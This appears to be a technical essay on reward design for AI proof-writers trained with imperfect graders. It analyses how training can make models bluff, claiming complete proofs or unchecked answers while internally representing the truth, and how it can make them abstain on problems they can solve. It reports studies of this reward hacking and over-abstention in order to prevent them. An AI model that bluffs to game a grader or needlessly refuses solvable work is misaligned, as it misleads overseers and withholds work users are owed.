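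Partial credit alone does not remove the incentive to bluff. Suppose an incomplete argument deserves 3 points out of 7. A prover that admits the gap gets 3, while one that bluffs gets 3 if the grader detects the gap and 7 if it doesn't. Bluffing therefore has a higher expected score unless the marking scheme deducts points for falsely claiming a complete proof. If the grader misses the gap 5% of the time, a deduction of just over 0.2 points is enough. If it misses the gap half the time, the deduction has to exceed 4 points, which makes the score for a detected bluff negative.

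### Penalties and Chow's rule

Instead of paying for admissions, a developer can leave them at 0 and subtract λ for every rejected proof. If the grader accepts a submission with probability A, submitting earns A − λ(1 − A) on average. This is positive when

A > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

so a penalty of λ sets the same threshold as a payment of λ/(1 + λ) for admitting a gap. With a perfect grader, A equals c, and the condition is Chow's rule, which comes from C. K. Chow's 1970 work on recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. An imperfect grader shifts the threshold. The table shows how confident the prover must be for submitting to pay more.

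| Penalty λ | Perfect grader | Grader L | Grader S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always submit | Always submit | Always submit |
| 3/7 | 30% | 29% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 53% | 83% |
| 3 | 75% | 82% | Never submit |
| 9 | 90% | Never submit | Never submit |

False rejections limit how heavily a developer can penalise rejected proofs. The penalty must stay below TPR/(1 − TPR), which is 9 for L and 1.5 for S, because at that value even submitting a proof that is certainly valid only breaks even on average.

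Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the same reasoning to tests of language models, which they compare to students bluffing on written exams. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", abstaining never has a higher expected score than guessing, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. A target of 90% gives a penalty of 9 points, which works with an answer key but would leave nothing worth submitting to L.

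Stating a penalty in the prompt may have little effect if training never applied one. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong.

### How GRPO can erase the size of a payment

The thresholds above assume that training responds to the size of each reward. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that training with standard GRPO often doesn't. When a group contains only two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation leaves advantages that depend only on how many attempts received each reward. In a group with 14 rejected proofs and two admissions, each admission has an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 0.3 or 0.01.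 If the 14 proofs are accepted instead, each admission has an advantage of −2.65, again regardless of its reward. The size of the reward matters only if the group contains accepted proofs, rejected proofs and admissions.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on questions whose prompts stated different accuracy targets, with matching penalties. With standard GRPO, the model abstained about equally often at every target. They then removed the division and rescaled the rewards so that the largest penalties would not dominate training. After these changes, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased abstentions from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the remaining questions rose from about 68% to 81%.

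The division also changes the threshold once submissions become rare. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, consider groups that contain at most one answer and otherwise only abstentions. In a group of 16, that answer's advantage is +3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Training then favours answering whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, as if the penalty were 1. A penalty of 4.5, meant to require 82% confidence, would require only 50%. For a proof, the chance of acceptance has to exceed 50%, which under S still requires 83% confidence that the proof is valid.

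### Unchecked claims against checked work

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested when training favours a bluff over an honest attempt. They gave a reward of b for a claim that needed no evidence, and a reward of r for the opposite claim if a program accepted the evidence for it.

Their main task uses Datalog, a simple logic language. Each problem gives some facts, some rules for deriving further statements, and a goal, and the model must answer whether the goal is "derivable" or "underivable". To earn r for "underivable", it must list every statement that follows from the facts and rules, and a program checks the list. Answering "derivable" earns 1 with a valid proof and b without one, so a model that bluffs "derivable" when the goal does not follow always earns b. In the programming task, the model judges whether a short Python function is correct. Answering "correct"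 earns b without a check, and answering "buggy" earns r if the model supplies an input on which the function fails.

Let p be the share of the starting model's honest attempts whose evidence passes the check. An honest attempt gets an average reward of pr, where r is the reward for passing, and a bluff gets b. Bottman and Oblomkov used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so in any group that contains both, the honest attempts' expected advantage exceeds the bluffs' by pr − b. The simplest prediction is that the model keeps making honest attempts when pr/b is above 1.

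A proof grader has no explicit b, but a bluff that it accepts half the time earns 0.5 on average. An honest attempt earns about p × TPR, where p is the chance that the proof is valid and TPR is the grader's acceptance rate for valid proofs. This ignores flawed attempts that also pass. If the bluff passes half the time under both L and S, honest attempts earn more than the bluff when over 56% of them are valid under L, or over 83% under S. Strictness therefore helps only if it reduces the acceptance rate for bluffs by a larger factor than it reduces the acceptance rate for valid proofs.

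Bottman and Oblomkov measured honesty as the share of underivable goals or buggy programs that the model labelled as such. A run survived if this share was at least 60% at the end and collapsed if it was at most 20%. For each starting model, the table gives the nearest values of pr/b on either side of the change between survival and collapse. "Sharpened" models had an earlier round of training that rewarded only valid evidence.

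| Starting model | p | All runs collapsed at | All runs survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Same, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Same, sharpened | 0.77 | – | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |

No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed, although three programming runs ended between the two cut-offs. The prediction needed only a success rate measured before training, with no fitted constants. It wrongly predicted collapse for some runs just below 1, and it did not predict that runs just above 1 would first become less honest.

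A fuller condition explains both exceptions. To a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the current success rate of honest attempts, weighted towards problems on which the model still gives both answers. The term κ is the pull from problems on which the unchecked answer is right, such as programs that really are correct:

κ = s × (W_o × g) ÷ (W_t × b)

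Here h is the probability that the model answers "buggy" or "underivable". W_t is the sum of h(1 − h) over problems where that answer is right, and W_o is the same sum over problems where it is wrong. The gap g is how much more reward the right answer gets on the problems in W_o. The factor s measures how strongly an update on one kind of problem changes the answers on the other. Both p̃ and κ change during training.

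### The checker and the lottery

Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery to isolate the effect of rising skill. The lottery ignored the evidence and had probability p of giving an honest answer a reward of r, so both methods gave the same average reward at the start. As the evidence improved, only the checker gave more reward.

At pr/b = 0.95 on the easier Datalog task, honesty fell at first in all eight runs. It recovered to between 68% and 85% in the four runs with the checker, but ended at 1% or less in the four with the lottery. With the checker, the success rate on new problems rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which raised pr/b to at least 1.06 before honest attempts disappeared. About 11 points of the 12-point rise in the validity of the model's attempts came from improvement rather than from choosing easier problems. Across nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold,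 all nine runs with the lottery collapsed, while five with the checker survived and two ended between survival and collapse.

Below the threshold, bluffs crowd out honest attempts, and the model recovers only if its attempts improve quickly enough. This is the race the title refers to. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that each run on the harder Datalog task at pr/b = 0.92 would have a 4–13% chance of surviving with the checker and no chance with the lottery. No run survived, but the three with the checker ended at 20–47% honesty and the three with the lottery at almost zero.

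Among honest attempts, the lottery has J = 0. A proof grader with a positive J falls between the lottery and the exact checker, so attempts should still improve, but more slowly than with the exact checker. A prover close to the threshold might then lose a race that it would win with exact checking.

On the easier Datalog task, "bluffing" is an apt term because the collapsed models still represented internally whether a goal was derivable, but their answers no longer reflected it. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier to detect derivability from the starting model's internal activations. Applied unchanged to the collapsed models, it ranked a derivable goal above an underivable one 92–99% of the time.

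### The early dip and the ceiling

κ is large at the start of training. The model quickly learns to stop answering "buggy" on correct programs, and this habit spreads to programs that do have bugs. Once the model answers "correct" almost every time on correct programs, those programs produce few mixed groups, so κ shrinks and honesty can recover.

On the easier Datalog task, honesty fell from 99% to 84–94% in runs with the checker at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, then returned to 94–98%. It fell much further on the programming task. The table shows the two code models before training and after 100 steps, except for Phi's run at 1.25, which lasted 200 steps. Each row covers one run per model.

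| pr/b | Coder: bugs found | Coder: correct programs called correct | Phi: bugs found | Phi: correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At κ = 1.25, the coder's share of bugs found dropped to zero before climbing back to 39%. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained the coder only on buggy programs, which makes κ zero, the dip disappeared, but within 30 steps the coder was labeling every correct program buggy.

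The last row shows that the ratio has an upper limit. If honest answers on buggy programs are rewarded too heavily, the models start calling correct programs buggy too. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from measurements on the starting models that this would begin at a ratio of about 2.15 to 2.2, and the results at 2 and 3 fit that prediction. A prover rewarded too heavily for pointing out gaps could similarly start reporting gaps in complete proofs.

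### Generous, then cut

A model can stay honest at a low r/b if it has already improved at a higher one. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with pr/b above 1 and lowering r/b only when the model's new success rate will keep pr/b above 1. Their schedule starts with a generous reward for checked work but keeps the check exact, so it is not an argument for starting with a lenient grader.

In one run on the easier Datalog task, a model trained at a ratio of 3 for 100 steps, and then the ratio was cut to 0.95, measured with the original success rate. Honesty stayed between 89% and 99% for another 100 steps. In models trained at 0.95 from the start, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering. When the generous phase used the lottery, the success rate did not rise, and honesty fell to 29% after the cut, then ended at 83%.

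The benefit lasted longer on the harder task. The generous phase there was the sharpening described above, which raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. Three runs from the sharpened model ended at 78–82% honesty, compared with 20–47% for three runs from the original model at the same payoff.

The evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, trained for at most 200 steps. Many of the measured thresholds are based on one run at each end. The tasks also have the model choose between two labels, whereas a model writing a prose proof can disguise a gap to varying degrees.

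### When the prover gives up too readily

Bottman and Oblomkov's third task reverses the roles by making "I don't know" the answer with a guaranteed reward. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered school-level word problems for a reward of 1 if right, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ if wrong. Adding λ to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged and gives b = λ for "I don't know", r = 1 + λ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Collapse here means that the model says "I don't know" to problems it could have solved.

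The model's initial accuracy was 70.1%, so the critical penalty, where pr/b = 1, is 0.701/0.299 ≈ 2.34. The table shows how often the model abstained on new problems after 100 steps, compared with 2% before training.

| Penalty | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | At least 99% (two runs) |

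At a penalty of 2.9, the model's accuracy passed 75% within 40 steps, early enough that it kept answering. At a penalty of 9.4, accuracy reached only 77–80% before the model stopped answering. It then abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

Mohamadi and colleagues observed both temporary and permanent excessive abstention on logic puzzles when they penalized wrong answers. With a penalty of 10, abstentions on easy puzzles rose to 97% by step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything. On harder competition-style mathematics, a penalty of 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of problems.

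An ideal decision-maker would abstain only on hard questions, but Che and colleagues explain why training can make a model abstain on easy ones too. The model abstains in the same way on every question, so reinforcing abstention on hard questions also makes it more likely on easy ones. As the model approaches total abstention, the reward's pull towards answering and the pull of a KL penalty both shrink to zero, because both are proportional to how often the model still answers.

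Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on a mixture of factual questions for which answering everything earned less reward than answering nothing. On 500 easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from nearly 1 to below 0.01 within ten steps in all three runs. When forced to answer those questions, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. Removing the reward signal from the hard questions prevented the drop. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model showed the same drop by step 10, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

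Proof training faces the same danger because it concentrates on hard problems. With a = 0.3, admitting a gap earns more reward than an average submission on every problem where fewer than 29% of attempts are valid under L, or fewer than 50% under S. Until the prover can tell its good proofs from its bad ones, training on any of these problems pushes it towards admitting a gap. A stricter grader increases the number of such problems unless the developer also lowers the reward for admitting a gap.

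It can be difficult to choose the reward for admitting a gap by trial and error. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to solve a maze or retreat to a safe square. The network almost never retreated when the reward for retreating was 0.1, and always retreated at every tested reward of 0.3 or more. Only a narrow range between these values gave useful behaviour.

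They replaced the average reward with a different objective:

(1 − a) × log(probability of success) + a × log(probability of no error)

where a is the value placed on retreating. The first logarithm falls without limit as successes disappear, so the pull back towards attempting the task does not fade. On AIME problems, a language model trained this way and told to be cautious made errors 8.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% for standard training, and its success rate was only 3.1 points lower.

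This objective can get the prover to attempt proofs again only if some attempts succeed. In a group with no accepted proofs, it still favours admitting a gap over submitting a proof that is rejected. At a 2% success rate, a group of 16 submissions contains no accepted proof 33% of the time under L and 76% of the time under S. Strict grading therefore leaves fewer groups that can train the prover to resume its attempts.

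### Paying for an accurate self-assessment

Another approach requires the prover to submit its best attempt and assess it separately, so it can admit a gap without giving up the chance of acceptance. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had models state a numerical confidence with each answer. From the correctness reward they subtracted a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. The average penalty is smallest when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right.

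DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a version of this idea for proofs. When Shao and colleagues asked the prover to write a proof and analyse it in the same response, it tended to claim the proof was correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. They therefore made the prover score its own work on the grader's scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, and changed the reward to

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the prover's own score, and m is the same grader's score for the quality of the self-analysis. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. The table shows the reward when m = 1.

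| Grader's score | Prover claims 1 | Prover claims 0.5 | Prover claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Whatever score the grader gives, the prover earns the most reward when its self-assessment matches that score. If the grader rejects the proof, admitting failure earns 0.24 and claiming success earns 0. An accepted proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1, so the prover still has a reason to attempt the problem.

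The prover's incentive to improve its proof depends on the weights given to correctness and calibration. Suppose the grader gives only 0 or 1 and accepts the proof with probability A. If A is below one half, the prover does best to claim a score of 0, and its expected reward is 0.24 + 0.52A, which rises as the proof improves. If the weights were swapped, the expected reward would be 0.76 − 0.52A, and the prover would do better to write a hopeless proof and correctly label it worthless. Che and colleagues derive a similar result for the Brier score and recommend giving correctness more weight than calibration.

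When the grader rejects every proof in a group, the accuracy of the self-assessments can be the only source of differences in reward. If two of 16 attempts admit failure and the others claim success, standard GRPO gives each of the two an advantage of +2.65. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the smaller weight on self-assessment does not reduce its effect on problems the prover cannot solve.

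The self-assessment reward depends on how well the prover predicts the grader's verdict, which may be wrong. Claiming success earns more reward when the grader is more likely to accept the proof than reject it, which requires 53% confidence in the proof under L and 83% under S. If the prover has found a bluff that the grader reliably accepts, calling it a complete proof earns 1 and admitting the gap earns 0.76. The grader's check of the self-analysis cannot correct this, because a self-score of 0 for a proof that the grader scored 1 makes the second term of the reward zero. The reward can therefore encourage false claims about flaws the grader misses, even if it discourages them about flaws the grader catches.

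Shao and colleagues report that when the finished model did not fully solve a competition problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof. On shortlisted problems for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the proofs it rated highest scored well above its average, according to the researchers' own grader. Both results are for the whole system, so they do not isolate the effect of the self-assessment reward.

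Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, largely followed this design when they trained Nemotron 3 Ultra to write proofs, but changed the weights from 0.76 and 0.24 to 1 and 0. Their prover still improved quickly, so a prover can learn to write better proofs without the second term. But with those weights, admitting a gap earns no extra reward, as in the case a = 0, and we can't tell from a rising proof score whether the prover has become more or less likely to bluff.

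## How harsh grading narrows the search for proofs

A stricter grader keeps more flawed proofs out of training, but the prover learns from fewer of the valid proofs it writes. Grader S rejects 40% of valid proofs, which is close to a rate measured for a real reward model. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39.2% of correct answers and accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted ones. Losing valid proofs slows learning and can change which problems and methods the prover learns from.

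### Groups with no accepted proof

The prover learns nothing from a group of 16 attempts if the grader rejects them all. This happens with probability (1 − a)¹⁶, where a is the grader's overall acceptance rate. The grader accepts at least one valid proof with probability 1 − (1 − q × TPR)¹⁶, where q is the fraction of attempts that are valid and TPR is the fraction of valid proofs the grader accepts. In groups that fit neither case, the grader accepts only flawed proofs.

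| Success rate | Grader | No proof accepted | At least one valid proof accepted | Only flawed proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Perfect | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.5% | L | 41% | 7% | 52% |
| 0.5% | S | 88% | 5% | 7% |
| 2% | Perfect | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| 2% | L | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| 2% | S | 76% | 18% | 6% |
| 10% | Perfect | 19% | 81% | 0% |
| 10% | L | 10% | 78% | 12% |
| 10% | S | 34% | 63% | 3% |

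At a 2% success rate, replacing the lenient grader (L) with the strict one (S) more than doubles the share of groups that provide no learning signal. Most of the increase comes from the 72% of groups that contain no valid proof, where L produces a signal only by accepting flawed proofs. S loses useful signal in the remaining groups, because it rejects every valid proof in 36% of them, compared with 9% for L.

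A developer can make up for this by sampling more attempts per problem. With 24 attempts, S accepts a valid proof in 25% of groups, the same as L with 16, and in 8% of groups the only proofs it accepts are flawed. This requires 50% more attempts, each of which can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

Some variants of GRPO discard groups in which every reward is the same. The discarded groups don't take up space in a batch, but the prover still has to write the attempts in them. At a 2% success rate, it writes an average of 5.7 groups under S, and 4.0 under L, for each group with an accepted valid proof.

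These figures assume that the grader's errors on different attempts are independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of answer checkers in which failures on eight attempts at the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, although the problems' difficulty may explain part of this. In the extreme case, S would accept every valid proof on 60% of problems and none on the other 40%. At a 10% success rate, the share of groups with an accepted valid proof would then fall from 63% to 49%. More training would not help with the 40%, because S would never reward a valid proof on them, whereas with independent errors a problem that provides no learning signal on one pass may provide one on the next.

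*VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that language models had written to check the work of AI agents. Programs that rejected every attempt at their task, right or wrong, produced 87.9–96.0% of all false rejections. Proof grading could have a similar weakness because each problem has its own marking scheme. Ma and colleagues report that experts considered about 85% of their model-written schemes reasonable and of high quality. A bad scheme among the rest could make the grader reject every proof of one problem throughout training while barely changing its average error rate.

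### The measured cost of false rejections

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this loss on mathematics problems with final answers. They asked two language models to compare 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected with the answer key. Both models judged 38.5% of the responses correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found only one mistake. The most common causes of the wrong rejections were answers containing ordinary language, formatting differences and different mathematical notation. The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the false rejection rate.

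They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 hard problems, with eight attempts at each. Early in training, the checker marked all eight attempts wrong on 50% of problems, while the language models did so on only 35%. So nearly a third of the problems from which Qwen learned nothing had at least one correct attempt. The difference between the checker and the language models shrank later in training.

To correct false rejections, Xu and colleagues added a small language model that rechecks only the responses the rules reject. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised the average score after training from 51.82 to 54.46 and made each training step about 6% longer. Without the second check, false rejections slowed early learning and lowered the final score of the model being trained.

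This second check can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it makes the grading more lenient. That was fairly safe here because rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers to mathematics problems. Gupta and Joshi put the checkers' precision at 99% or more, but note that the small model's false acceptance rate is unreported. Adding a second check of this kind is riskier for a proof grader that already accepts many flawed proofs.

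### More false rejections on harder problems

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's answers without an answer key. They divided the problems into four equal groups by how often the models solved them. The models accepted correct answers more reliably on easier problems, but their ability to catch wrong answers showed no clear trend. According to Gupta and Joshi, the models in the study rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest group and 0.6% in the easiest.

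One reason is that the judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In 39.1% of its false rejections on hard problems, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own solution. False rejections also rose with difficulty for two models that reasoned at length before judging. The models are old, and newer ones would find many of these problems easy, but a prover's training problems also get harder as models improve.

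A proof grader does not compare final answers, so it cannot make quite the same mistake, but it may still reject a correct step because it cannot work out why the step is true. A reference solution should help. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme, it gave good proofs higher marks.

An average false rejection rate can hide the problem because most valid proofs in a test set usually come from easier problems. Suppose a test set has 900 valid proofs of easy problems and 100 of hard ones, and the grader rejects 0.6% of the proofs of easy problems and 49% of the proofs of hard ones. Its overall false rejection rate is 5.4%, which looks low, but it rejects about half of the valid proofs on the problems where the prover has most to learn.

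Accuracy is an even less informative measure. When valid solutions are rare, a grader can achieve high accuracy by rejecting everything, as Nie and colleagues point out. At a 2% success rate, such a grader would be right 98% of the time but give the prover nothing to learn from.

### What strict graders object to in valid proofs

Valid proofs also differ in style, and graders object to some styles more than others. Ma and colleagues found that when ProofGrader gave a proof too little credit, it had often marked down a correct proof because of an early misstep, deducted points twice for the same flaw, or required justification for very small steps.

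A prover could avoid the first objection by removing false starts from its final text, which would probably improve the proof. The demand for small justifications is more of a problem because it encourages the prover to write more, and extra detail helps only if it prevents enough objections. Suppose a valid proof has 20 steps and the grader raises a baseless objection to each with a probability of 2%. The proof passes 67% of the time. If the prover splits each step in two and the objection rate stays at 2% per step, the pass rate falls to 45%. To match the original pass rate, the extra detail must halve the objection rate to 1%. A strict grader can therefore reward either longer or shorter proofs.

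Harsh grading can also penalize proofs that shorten repeated arguments. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes a check for missing steps and reviews 17 solutions on which it disagreed with GPT-5.4. The check had wrongly accepted ten solutions that omitted an important step and wrongly rejected three, two of which used the same kind of reasoning several times. A prover that writes "the remaining cases are similar" may be hiding a gap or just avoiding repetition, and a grader that always objects to the phrase would reject both kinds of proof.

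Graders may also favour familiar methods. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models are more likely to accept wrong solutions that resemble their own. This does not show that they reject valid but unfamiliar ones, but a grader that did would favour conventional proofs. Strict instructions can create the same bias. Ma and colleagues told their human experts to treat the marking scheme as a guide, so that a valid new method would receive full credit, but their literal instruction for models penalised any deviation from it.

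### Why the commonest valid method wins

Training can reduce the variety of methods even if the grader makes no errors. Suppose that a problem has two valid methods, with shares π₁ and π₂ of all attempts and average advantages A₁ and A₂. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, the balance between them changes according to

change in ln(π₁/π₂) ∝ π₁A₁ − π₂A₂

If the grader accepts both methods equally often, A₁ equals A₂, and the more common method's lead grows because training reinforces it in more attempts. Rad and colleagues prove that the valid method that is most common at the start eventually displaces the others, unless two or more are tied for first place. This result does not follow from the simpler growth rule, and neither version accounts for the parameters that methods share in a real language model.

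The equations make it possible to calculate how much variety the prover loses as it improves. Let r be the commoner method's share of valid proofs, and suppose that all flawed proofs are of one type. Then

(2r − 1)³ ÷ (r²(1 − r)²)

grows in proportion to the odds of success, q/(1 − q). If the methods start with 60% and 40% of valid proofs, the second falls to 18% by the time the success rate has risen from 10% to 90%, and to 8% at a success rate of 99%. If it starts with 10% of valid proofs, it falls to 1.4% at a success rate of 90%.

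This relation does not depend on the grader's error rates. If errors are random, a prover trained to a given success rate would therefore lose the same amount of variety on average with L, S or a perfect grader. It would take longer to reach that success rate with some graders than with others. Harsh grading reduces variety further only if it rejects some valid methods more often than others.

### When the grader rejects one method more often

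An average false rejection rate of 40% can hide large differences between methods. Suppose that 80% of valid proofs use a conventional method, which S accepts 70% of the time, and 20% use an unconventional one, which S accepts 20% of the time. S accepts 60% of valid proofs overall. The table applies the growth rule, starting from a success rate of 2%.

| Stage | Conventional proofs | Unconventional proofs | Flawed proofs | Overall acceptance rate |
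|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.6% | 0.4% | 98% | 1.7% |
| Unconventional proofs peak | 28% | 0.7% | 71% | 20% |
| Later | 90% | 0.24% | 10% | 63% |

At first, the unconventional method becomes more common because its 20% chance of acceptance is far above the average. It starts to become less common once the average passes 20%, although its proofs are as valid as before and the grader has not changed. By the last row, its share of valid proofs has fallen from 20% to about 0.3%.

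The reversal occurs because a rejected proof's advantage depends on how many other attempts in its group the grader accepts. If the grader rejects a valid proof and the other attempts in a group of 16, the proof's advantage is zero. If it accepts one of the others, the rejected proof's advantage is −0.26, which falls to −0.58 with four acceptances and −1 with eight. As the prover improves and the grader accepts more of its attempts, a false rejection therefore begins to penalize the valid proof instead of only failing to reinforce it.

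A lenient grader can have the same bias with less effect. Suppose L accepts the conventional method 92.5% of the time and the unconventional one 80% of the time, for an average of 90%. When flawed proofs have fallen to 10% of attempts, the unconventional method accounts for 8.4%, compared with 0.24% under S. The growth rule favors rare methods, so Rad and colleagues' equations would predict a larger loss under either grader.

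Losing an unconventional method matters most if it is the only one that works on some harder problem. In Rad and colleagues' equations, training cannot bring back a method that has disappeared completely. They relate this to earlier findings that reinforcement learning can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts.

Gupta and Joshi describe a related loss in models trained to agree with the majority of their own answers. This reward rejects any correct answer that only a minority of attempts reach. Across three models, training removed the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and added it for only 0.7%, while the average success rate stayed level or rose. The reward also accepts wrong majority answers, so false rejections may not explain the whole loss.

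### Formats are easier to replace than methods

False rejections do little lasting harm when the prover can avoid them without giving up anything useful. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, models stopped using a rejected delimiter or found a way around a ban on English. Under the ban, the grader at first rejected nearly every correct answer, but the false rejection rate fell quickly once the models found answers that passed. Gupta and Joshi mention another model that learned to put its answer in the box its checker required.

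The models could change format easily because the same calculation works in any notation or language. A prover can likewise learn to number its lemmas if the grader rewards that. But if the grader tends to reject coordinate proofs in geometry, the prover must find a different argument, and on some problems it may not have one. Egashira and colleagues note that if a grader rejects every answer in a whole subject area, training in that area can at best plateau, because the prover has no accepted alternative to learn from.

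### Keeping a signal on hard problems

The QED-Nano recipe limits the number of groups with no signal by filtering the problems, sampling 16 attempts at each and scoring proofs from 0 to 7. To filter the problems, Qu and colleagues had the starting model attempt each one 128 times and identified those it never solved. They graded these attempts with the same grader model they later used in training.

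The grader's errors carry over to such a filter. If the prover solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts, S would reject all 128 attempts 36% of the time, and the developer would discard a problem the prover could have learned from. With L, the filter would instead keep almost every problem that the prover cannot solve at all, because L would accept at least one of 128 flawed proofs 99.9% of the time.

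After filtering, 2–3% of QED-Nano's groups had no success. If the remaining problems were all equally hard, this would imply an acceptance rate of about 21%, far above the rates in the example with a 2% success rate. Filtering therefore avoids such groups mainly by leaving out the hardest problems, and a prover trained this way still needs another source of signal to make progress on those problems.

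Scores from 0 to 7 can distinguish between attempts that an accept-or-reject grader would reject alike. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested finer scoring on medical and scientific questions. A judge assessed each response against several criteria, either with true-or-false verdicts or with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the share of response pairs with equal rewards in all eight settings. In seven of them, ratings also reduced the share of groups in which every response received the same reward.

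Models trained with ratings scored higher than those trained with true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight that used the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B. Yet that judge was less accurate with ratings in all four settings where Zhang and colleagues tested it. A somewhat less accurate grader can therefore train a better model if it gives different scores to more of the attempts. The true-or-false verdicts already allowed partial credit because each response was judged on several criteria. A single accept-or-reject verdict on a proof allows none, so replacing it with a 0-to-7 score could reduce ties even more.

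Partial credit is risky when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If one attempt scores a single point and the other 15 score zero, that attempt has an advantage of +3.87, as large as if it were the only complete proof in the group. This is useful if the point reflects a real first step, but if the grader awarded it by mistake, training reinforces the mistake just as strongly. On hard problems, a grader's ability to tell a worthless attempt from a slightly promising one can therefore matter as much as the threshold it sets for a complete proof.

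Another option is to use a less reliable signal only when the main one provides no guidance. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Agrawal and colleagues with a process reward model, which scores individual steps. When its scores were the main reward, the trained model learned to exploit them. Using them only when every attempt in a group had failed avoided the problem.

Qu and colleagues also suggest tightening the marking schemes gradually during training to encourage more rigorous proofs. By the time the grader becomes strict, the prover should succeed often enough that fewer groups provide no learning signal. But false rejections then start to count against valid proofs, so the stricter grader must not reject some valid methods more often than others.

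### Evidence from proof training

There is little direct evidence that strict proof graders reduce the variety of methods or lengthen proofs. QED-Nano's outputs grew longer during reinforcement learning, but they include the model's reasoning as well as its finished proof. Models trained only on final answers also tend to produce longer outputs. When Qu and colleagues started from a version that had learned to write at excessive length, reinforcement learning shortened its outputs.

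An experienced evaluator on Qu and colleagues' team read a sample of the finished proofs and found them well structured and explicit, but the geometry proofs tended strongly towards heavy computation. The team suspects that current reinforcement learning methods favour this style over looking for an elegant idea early on. But most language models show the same tendency, and the team did not train a second prover with a more lenient or stricter grader. The results cannot separate the effect of strictness from the effects of the starting model, the example proofs it learned from and the training method.

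The experiment by Mang and colleagues compared two rewards, and it partly suggests that stricter grading need not narrow the search. Their marking-scheme reward led to longer solutions, but also to sound solutions for many more contest problems. The marking scheme was stricter about reasoning but still gave partial credit, so it could penalise unsupported answers without giving every incomplete solution a zero.

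## Choosing the acceptance threshold

Unless the grader improves, a developer can reduce false acceptances only by increasing false rejections, and vice versa. Choosing an acceptance threshold therefore means deciding how many false rejections to tolerate to avoid one false acceptance. If each kind of error does a fixed amount of harm, a short calculation gives the best threshold. The amounts of harm are very different in training and in a search for a single proof, so a threshold that suits one can be a poor choice for the other.

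### The slope rule

Let C_A be the cost of accepting a flawed proof and C_R the cost of rejecting a valid one. If a share q of attempts are valid, the average cost per attempt is

(1 − q) × FPR × C_A + q × (1 − TPR) × C_R

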